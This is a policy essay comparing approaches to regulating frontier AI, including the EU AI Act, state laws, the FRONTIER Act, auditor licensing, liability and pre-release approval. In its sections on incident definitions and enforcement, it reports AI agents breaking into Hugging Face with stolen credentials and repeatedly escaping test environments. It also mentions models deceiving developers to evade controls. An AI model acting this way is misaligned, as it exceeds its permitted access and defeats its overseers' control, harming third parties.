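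California legislators tried to deal with the falling price of computation by amending SB 1047 to cover only models that also cost at least $100 million in computing to train. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary of commerce review its thresholds at least every two years, taking efficiency into account, but the under secretary could only raise them. Higher thresholds would release ordinary models from the law, but Congress would have to change the statute to cover a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below them. By contrast, the European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations if its capabilities are equivalent.

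The computation a model uses after training also affects what it can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer. A training threshold doesn't count that extra computation. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models of the time in mathematics and coding, even though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Examples like this show that a small model can have abilities that legislators expected only in large ones, but a few of them aren't enough to measure how quickly a threshold goes out of date.

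Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better technical test, and they don't object to rough stand-ins as such, which the law uses all the time. A compute threshold still works tolerably as a first filter if someone can correct it in both directions.

### Companies

They propose regulating the developer. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and expect the list to change much more slowly than the technology.

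Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, which makes sense because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if its internal controls fail, so American law regulates much of banking by regulating the bank itself. An AI developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold, or use an unreleased model to trade on the financial markets. A rule about the properties of individual models would miss much of this.

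Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so lawmakers who required a report for each new one would have to decide how much change makes a model new. If the rules applied to the company, it could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or running. It would report separately if it made a major decision between those reports.

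This is a good case for regulating what companies do, but a weaker one for using their size to decide which companies to cover. A law can instead cover any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and regulate that company's security, staff vetting and internal controls. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid would bring many of the same benefits and call it a sensible intermediate step. It would still have a compute threshold's problems with counting operations.

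A company might try to escape a $1 billion spending threshold by dividing its research between two subsidiaries that each spend $750 million. Courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be hard to hide. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about dangerous abilities spreading to small companies. If a firm with 30 employees could train a model that helped people make biological weapons, a law for the largest developers would not cover it. They say they have no very good answer to this, though they argue that the leading firms would still need special supervision and that society should make its infrastructure harder to attack.

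The FRONTIER Act combines both tests. The duties in each row of the table apply only to a company that meets every condition in that row. The bill adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the company's own.

| Tier | Training computation | Revenue in the past 36 months | AI development spending in the past 36 months | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Has started training a model above 10^26 operations | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
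| Very large frontier developer | The same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

Requiring both revenue and spending exempts a profitable company that does little AI research, but it also creates a gap. A start-up could raise $6 billion from investors, spend $4 billion of it on a model above the threshold, use the model only for its own research and sell nothing. With no revenue, it would not count as a large developer or have to publish a framework, even though outsiders would know less about its model than about any commercial product. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, which is based only on spending, would cover this company. The under secretary could not close the gap, because the bill allows the dollar thresholds to be raised but not lowered.

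### Uses, and the EU AI Act

The European Commission describes the AI Act as risk-based rules for "specific uses of AI". The Act bans some practices and treats others as high-risk. Most AI systems, such as spam filters and video games, face no special duties. Most of the Act's duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and others fall on the "deployer", an organisation that uses the system in its work.

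The banned practices include social scoring, manipulative or deceptive techniques, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with limited exceptions. Police use of live facial recognition in public places is also banned except for certain serious purposes. In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and these have applied since 2 December. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the new bans if it sells a system intended to generate such material, or if its system foreseeably and repeatably does so and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. These bans on a use therefore also require makers of general image generators to build safeguards.

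One group of high-risk systems is AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The other is AI for a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, checking and documenting that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, security and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. For some systems an independent body has to check the work, but for most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself, so the company that profits from a sale also certifies the product. Some commentators want independent assessments of high-risk systems before deployment.

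General-purpose models did not fit a scheme based on uses, because a chatbot's developer cannot list everything people will do with it. After the rise of ChatGPT, the EU therefore added separate duties for providers of these models. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

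The fine for using or selling a banned system can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice and €300 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. For small firms, the limit is the fixed amount or the percentage, whichever is lower.

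The main dates, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are these:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people about chatbots and deepfakes; enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on sexual images; machine-readable marking of AI content by generators already on sale before August 2026 |
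| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Act's rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them by 16 months in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect six days before that date. Companies were waiting for technical standards setting out how to comply, and the European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 target, according to the European Commission. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules.

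*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time, and that the underlying problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are also fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same difficulty in 2027.

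The delay also gives vendors longer to launch systems that the duties may never cover. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although the rules are stricter for systems for public authorities. A vendor that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would need one.

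Rules about uses have a more general limit because, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, some of the most serious dangers arise during training, before anyone uses the model. If a model has learned to deceive people, its users are unlikely to notice and may be among the victims. An office manager who follows instructions about when to let a person check the output still cannot examine what training did to the model.

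### Colorado and Texas

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The old law required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year. Its replacement, signed in May 2026, drops both duties and mainly requires companies to tell people about individual decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects that the law exempts many industries and gives individuals no right to sue under it.

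Enforcement will probably start after the law takes effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the old statute, and a court order in that case also covers the new one. The state adopted its final regulations in November, which gives xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). If xAI asks for one, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules.

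Texas also began with an ambitious proposal, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for a wide range of decisions. The legislature instead passed a narrower law, which has applied since January 2026 and forbids companies to develop or use AI in order to discriminate unlawfully, incite harm or produce certain illegal images. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action.

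### A chatbot that screens job applicants

In a hypothetical case, a retailer with shops in Denver, Dallas and Dublin receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. A manager pastes them into a general-purpose chatbot, asks it to rank the applicants, and rejects everyone outside the top 100. The chatbot runs on the model from the earlier calculation, which was trained using 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Nobody notices that it ranks women lower than equally qualified men.

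The FRONTIER Act would cover the model but would not help the rejected women, because its safety duties concern catastrophic risk, not unfair rejections. If the retailer switched to a small model trained with 10^24 operations, the bill would not apply, even though the ranking could be just as biased.

A rule for large companies would cover the chatbot's developer but not the retailer. It could require the developer to test its products for bias, which might reduce the problem for every customer. But the regulator would still know nothing about this manager's decision, and a small firm selling a specialised tool for ranking applicants would be below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their proposal for the new dangers of the most advanced systems and leave specialised decision tools to other laws.

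From December 2027, the EU's rules will address the hiring decision directly. A business that turns a general system to a high-risk use will then take on the duties of a provider (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The retailer would have to assess a system it did not build, without having seen the training data. The Act normally obliges the original provider to help with information and technical access, but the law firm Steptoe points out that this obligation does not apply if the provider has expressly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the retailer with the duties but without the information needed to meet them. A sensible retailer would probably buy a recruitment tool from a vendor that had already done the assessment.

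In Colorado the ranking would count as automated decision-making. *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the new law, includes rankings that guide or assist a decision about a person. From January the retailer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool, and it must describe the tool's part in the decision within 30 days of rejecting someone. Applicants can then correct false personal data, though not the score, and ask for a review by a trained person with authority to overrule the result. If 600 rejected applicants in Colorado all asked for a review, the manager could lose most of the time the chatbot had saved, but the law requires human review only where it is commercially reasonable.

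Texas's AI law would help the women in Dallas very little. The attorney general would have to prove that the retailer intended to discriminate, and a biased ranking that nobody noticed is not intentional. The women would have to rely on ordinary employment law, which still applies in all three places.

Any rule about uses also has to specify how much AI involvement brings a decision under the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised HB 1709 because it defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media or to have a chatbot help write the job description. Colorado's new law applies only if the AI's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The retailer's ranking easily meets that test. It is less clear whether the test is met if the chatbot only summarises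 each application for a manager who also reads the originals, and an employer that wants to avoid the law has an incentive to claim that this is what happened.

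## Disclosure, audits and liability

California, New York and Illinois let a frontier developer release any model, as long as it discloses certain information to the state and the public. The FRONTIER Act would add licensed auditors but still leave the release decision with the company. Such rules can still affect that decision, because a company that has to publish its risk assessments or pay for the damage it causes has a reason to hold back a dangerous model.

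### What the three states require

Each state's law centres on a safety framework that every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company must follow the framework, review it every year and publish its reasons for any important change within 30 days.

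The text of SB 53 that AGORA archives lists these topics but sets no minimum level of safety. If a new model exceeded the company's own danger threshold, the company could raise the threshold and release the model within two days. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model and justify the change within 30 days, which might embarrass it, but it would probably not have broken the law.

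The states differ on other points. The New York details below come from the statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois details come from a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
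| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In all three states, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. Nobody has reported an injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round the developer's controls also counts, but only if it shows a materially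 higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore argue that California's law did not require it to report the intrusion. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition, so OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control within 72 hours.

California and Illinois also forbid companies from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. In California, an employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem has to rely on general employment law. California has no auditors, so employees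 are the state's best source of information on whether a company is following its framework.

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Each year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check whether the developer has followed its own framework, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required annual audits but delayed them until 2030 so that a "nascent industry" of auditors could grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law did not include the audit requirement.

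The fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic would take in $1 million about every eight minutes at the annual revenue rate of $65 billion that Kahn reported. New York's law originally allowed fines ten times as large, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before the state amended it to match California's more closely (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers.

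New York and Illinois add a form of registration. To operate a frontier model there, a large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs, but no official reviews the model first.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The group replied that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law in effect requires only that a company adopt a voluntary plan, describe it honestly and not violate it (Fortune (2026)). The dispute points to a weakness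 in letting companies write their own rules, since a vaguer framework makes a breach harder to prove.

The Hugging Face intrusion drew a much stronger response. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August over what the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) called a complete lack of oversight. By the start of October, California had also subpoenaed OpenAI, Iowa was leading a group of 15 states seeking information, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories (Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*).

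California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had been escaping from their test environment, and that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta relies on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community, and on the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both are much older than SB 53 and cover how a company tests its models, whatever its framework contains, so the most important enforcement case so far depends little on the new AI statutes.

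### The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors

Under the US House of Representatives bill, the under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would check that companies corrected faults, and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

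Each very large developer would then choose a licensed auditor and give it access to the company's records, staff and systems. The auditor would judge whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, including for models the company used only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say how it planned to address any faults, and the auditor would have another seven to say whether the plan was good enough. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

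The auditor can recommend corrections but cannot order them. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day for a company that refuses access, misses a report or lies in one. Its penalty clause does not cover a company that declines to follow the auditor's recommendations. The under secretary's rules might fill this gap. If they do not, a company could release a model over its auditor's objections unless the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order.

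The developer would presumably pay the auditor, since it has to hire one. For the simpler yearly check on large developers, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result. It has no such explicit rule for the licensed auditors and leaves the under secretary to regulate their conflicts of interest.

An auditor would lose its licence if its plan was materially misleading, it departed seriously from the plan, it stopped being independent or its methods became obsolete. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. It could avoid this only by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to make it. Auditors would therefore have a good reason to put their criticisms in writing.

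Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects competition to keep standards high because companies will avoid auditors with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. The Commerce Department can also remove auditors that do biased or shoddy work. But a company that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. Suppose an auditor has three clients, each paying $30 million a year. If it severely criticises one of them, there is a 40% chance that the client will move to a rival, an expected loss of $12 million. If it keeps quiet, it risks losing its licence and all $90 million. Keeping quiet is cheaper unless the chance of losing the licence is above about 13%.

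The numbers are invented, but the comparison shows how much the government's checks on auditors matter. The bill lets the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check an auditor's findings. Using that power often would probably do more to keep auditors honest than competition for clients would.

Lawsuits would put almost no pressure on auditors. If a model caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the licensed auditor that had assessed it, except over a death or serious injury caused by the auditor's wilful misconduct. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and an auditor that had followed the rules would be protected from liability as a matter of law. If an auditor knowingly passed a dangerous model that then destroyed $5 billion of data without hurting anyone, the owners of the data could sue the developer but not the auditor.

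A single $5 billion claim would bankrupt the auditor in the example many times over, and few organisations would enter the business on those terms. This justifies a limit on damages, or immunity for honest mistakes. It is much harder to justify protecting deliberate dishonesty whenever the loss is only financial.

### Standards that the companies write themselves

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that companies are assessing themselves against standards they wrote. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses each of the three leading developers of abandoning or working around its own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to prevent it.

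ARI sets six minimum conditions for a federal law. Developers may advise on safety standards but not set them alone. The government must have final authority to set and enforce those standards. A model must pass a substantive evaluation before it reaches the public. The law must provide a fair procedure for restricting or pausing a model that poses a serious danger. Independent assessors must verify that companies comply. Federal law may override state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

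SB 53 fails most of these. The FRONTIER Act does better because the under secretary would write minimum requirements for the companies' frameworks and review them every year. It still doesn't require a model to pass anything before release. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for letting the developer weigh a risky model's benefits against its dangers when deciding whether to release it.

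The usual reply is that nobody has a tested outside standard to replace the companies' own. King argues that if Congress wrote today's technical criteria into a statute, they would soon be wrong, and that models might not remain the right thing to regulate. He prefers to let licensed specialists develop the methods, an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023 as "regulatory markets".

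Experience supports King's first point. The European standards bodies missed their deadline for the AI Act, and ARI itself accepts that no independent private market for safety assurance exists yet. It concludes that the government should do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to private assessors if good ones appear.

But the lack of a standard is also a problem for King's specialists, because a licensed auditor would have to decide whether a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk with no agreed way to measure either. Two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions, and the developer could hire the one whose methods suited it. The reply is therefore a good argument against fixing test scores in a statute, but a weak argument against letting a regulator set minimum standards and revise them as the evidence improves. King would give more money to CAISI, which already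 develops evaluation methods. An earlier draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord, which has no statute behind it, provides for safety teams, outside auditors and "robust internal controls" (quoted in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The deadline for hiring the auditors is a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

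The accord depends mainly on reputation and on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with an administration that has already used export controls against one of them. Older laws might give it some force. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, although it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise as general as "robust internal controls". If a signatory copied its promises into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for breaking them, so a cautious company lawyer would probably advise against doing so.

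### Liability and insurance

A developer that must compensate the people it harms has a reason to take care even if no regulator is watching. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, which the law applies to some unusually dangerous activities, the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

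Suppose that a safeguard costs $40 million and cuts the chance of a $2 billion accident from 5% to 1%. It prevents $80 million of expected damage, so it is worth buying. A company that will never have to pay for the accident saves $40 million by leaving the safeguard out, while a company that will have to pay in full should install it. In general, a developer that cares only about money will buy a safeguard if

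cost of the safeguard < reduction in the accident's probability × chance of having to pay × amount it would pay.

Liability gives companies the weakest incentive to prevent the disasters that worry legislators most, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of damage, and a $40 million safeguard would cut its chance from 0.1% to 0.02%. The safeguard would prevent $400 million of expected damage, ten times its cost. But a company with $20 billion in assets can lose at most $20 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its expected loss by only 0.08% of that, or $16 million. This is less than the safeguard costs, so the company will not buy it.

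The chance that a developer will have to pay may also be low. A criminal who uses AI to write malicious software may use several models, and the victim may never learn which ones. If the criminal ran an open-weight model on their own computer, its developer has no record of it. In the $2 billion example, if victims could trace the harm and win in court only a quarter of the time, the safeguard would save the company $20 million, and the company would again leave it out.

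Mandatory reports could help victims prove their cases, but the laws limit who sees them. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The FRONTIER Act would do the same for the government's copies of auditors' reports, though companies would have to publish redacted versions. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits for breaches of their AI acts, though victims keep their ordinary right to sue for harm.

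Compulsory insurance would cover damages beyond what a company could pay itself. If the law required $100 billion of cover, the safeguard in the second example would reduce the insurer's expected losses by $80 million. An insurer that could verify the safeguard could lower the premium by more than the safeguard's $40 million cost, so the company would buy the safeguard. The insurer would also want a strict auditor, because it would lose money if a lenient one missed a danger. This would correct much of the bias that arises when the developer chooses the auditor.

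Insurance against AI catastrophes is hard to find because insurers set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any. One flaw could also harm thousands of customers on the same day, so an insurer could not count on premiums from unaffected customers to cover the losses. American law handles a similar problem with nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and it caps their total liability. A scheme like that could work for large financial losses from AI, but it would do little about an engineered pandemic, because no payment could make up for the harm.

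### Preemption

Republicans in Washington have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. A proposal to bar states from enforcing such laws for ten years failed in July 2025, as the California Department of Justice noted. In December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that a defence bill "wasn't the best place" for a similar measure (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). The White House also issued an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

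The FRONTIER Act would create a federal safety system and take some power away from the states. Its sponsors want "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork", as one of them says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). King adds that contradictory state laws could force companies to build separate products. But the three existing laws do not contradict one another, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours satisfies all of them. For now the laws only duplicate paperwork, and any contradictions would come from laws that other states may pass later.

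The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI would probably survive because it rests on general laws. Whether SB 53 would survive is less certain. King understands the bill as overriding new state laws, but Saxena counts California's law among those the federal package would displace. The text forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations", and a court would have to decide whether that includes existing obligations.

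Timing is a more serious objection. ARI points out that preemption would begin immediately, while the audit market would take years to develop. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August and the companies' federal frameworks in March 2028. If the first auditor with room for a client received its licence that month, the very large developers would have until March 2029 to hire an auditor. Illinois's audits, due to start in 2028, might never take place.

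Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that an earlier draft would have ended preemption after three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states still opposed that draft because it would have preempted all state laws on model development. Preemption in the new version covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Congress could remove much of the risk by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty begins.

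In early September the bill was still before a House committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

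## Government approval before release

An approval system requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a model. No American law requires this for AI, but Americans have long accepted it for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Politicians who want it for AI usually start from one of those examples.

### How regulators approve aircraft, drugs and reactors

The application settles what the regulator is approving and by what standard. An aircraft maker applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers a design, and the two agree at the outset which safety rules the design must meet. A drug company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice, once before testing a new drug on people and again before selling it. The company may begin its first trial 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell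 the drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally also required two approvals, a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it.

The applicant produces most of the evidence at its own expense. Drug companies run trials that usually start with a few dozen people and end with hundreds or thousands, and FDA reviewers check the data. FAA pilots fly some of the tests of a new aircraft, but the agency lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. The NRC can't cause a meltdown to test a reactor, so it relies heavily on calculations of what would happen if several parts failed at once. Those calculations use decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. An AI regulator worried about engineered pandemics couldn't test for them directly either, and it would have no comparable data.

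The FDA then weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use. It aims to decide in about ten months, or six for a priority drug. The FAA decides a narrower question, whether the design meets the agreed rules. One rule requires an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, which engineers can check by bending a wing until it breaks. Approvals usually come with conditions. The FDA may limit who can prescribe a drug or require further studies, and an NRC licence sets limits on how the operator runs the reactor.

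Supervision continues after approval. The NRC stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, doctors and companies send the FDA reports of side effects, and all three agencies can suspend or withdraw what they have approved.

Even a long review can miss a fatal fault. In 2017, after about five years, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a modification of a design it first certified in 1967. Boeing had made some flight-control software more powerful during development, and later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about it. Two crashes killed 346 people before the FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The product had changed during the review and the reviewers relied on the company to tell them, and both problems would be worse with AI.

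### Where AI differs

AI developers retrain their models, connect them to new tools and adjust their safeguards after release, whereas a tablet made next year should be identical to the one the FDA approved. If every change needed a new approval, a company might put off fixing a security flaw, but without any further approvals, the approved version would soon no longer be the one in use. Drug law deals with this problem by requiring permission for major manufacturing changes and only a report for minor ones.

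Anthropic (2026) suggests a similar line in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A developer would have to publish a new assessment when it deployed a model that was materially more capable in a dangerous area than its earlier ones, or when it gave a comparable model materially weaker safeguards. The condition about safeguards matters because a company can make a model more dangerous by removing a filter, and a compute threshold would miss that change because it involves no new training.

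AI abilities are also hard to measure. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) includes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor's example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the final booking is correct, so they would pass an agent that made a serious mistake along the way. The article adds that no standard process yet exists for testing agents in the real world.

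AI models have far shorter release cycles than aircraft. According to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. An aircraft maker can accept that wait because a successful design sells for decades. If an AI company replaces its best model every four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of the time before the next release. The loss is reduced because the company can train its next model during the review and, if its rivals wait equally long, none of them gains on the others. Customers still get each improvement a month late, and foreign developers outside the system may catch up.

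Approval would be easier for AI in one respect, because officials would have few applicants and could get to know each one well. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. Khan suggests that the government could test the models itself instead of creating a new industry of private assessors.

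### Who tests, for how long, and who can refuse

Most American proposals would require testing but leave the release decision to the company. The toughest bill in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that did not comply could not deploy its model, even as a free download, and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

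A company that handed over everything could still release its model after an alarming report, because the ban depends only on cooperation. The bill would also require the Energy Department to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, to Congress within 360 days, and to develop options for "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

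Biometric Update says the fine is high enough to deter even the largest companies. That is doubtful, since at the revenue rate Kahn reported, the minimum fine would cost Anthropic less than 0.6% of its daily revenue. The ban itself would matter much more than the fine if a court were willing to enforce it with an order.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, proposed in July 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The NSA could offer guidance, but the company could release the model after 21 days without following it or waiting for the tests to finish. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill also doesn't provide a way to settle disagreements about the test results.

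Warner's bill covers models that perform well on tasks that pose serious risks, or that somebody could modify to do so. Unlike a compute threshold, this definition doesn't go out of date, but a developer may need to test its model before it knows whether the law applies. Companies would also have to enter covered models in a public register. The minimum fine for refusing access is only $100,000 a day, and the attorney general would first have to give the company seven days to comply.

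OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. OpenAI explicitly says that CAISI should not be able to block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could deploy the model without penalty.

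Khan objects that this system would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She would prefer a different default, such as a limited extension when CAISI runs out of time. She also accepts that there is a legitimate reason to keep a single government censor out of the process. Publication and liability may be enough for most harms, but neither can undo a catastrophe. If the FDA doesn't respond to an application in time, a small trial can begin, but a drug can't go on the market until the agency approves it. A similar AI rule could let a company share a model with a few trusted customers after 30 days and require a completed review before general release.

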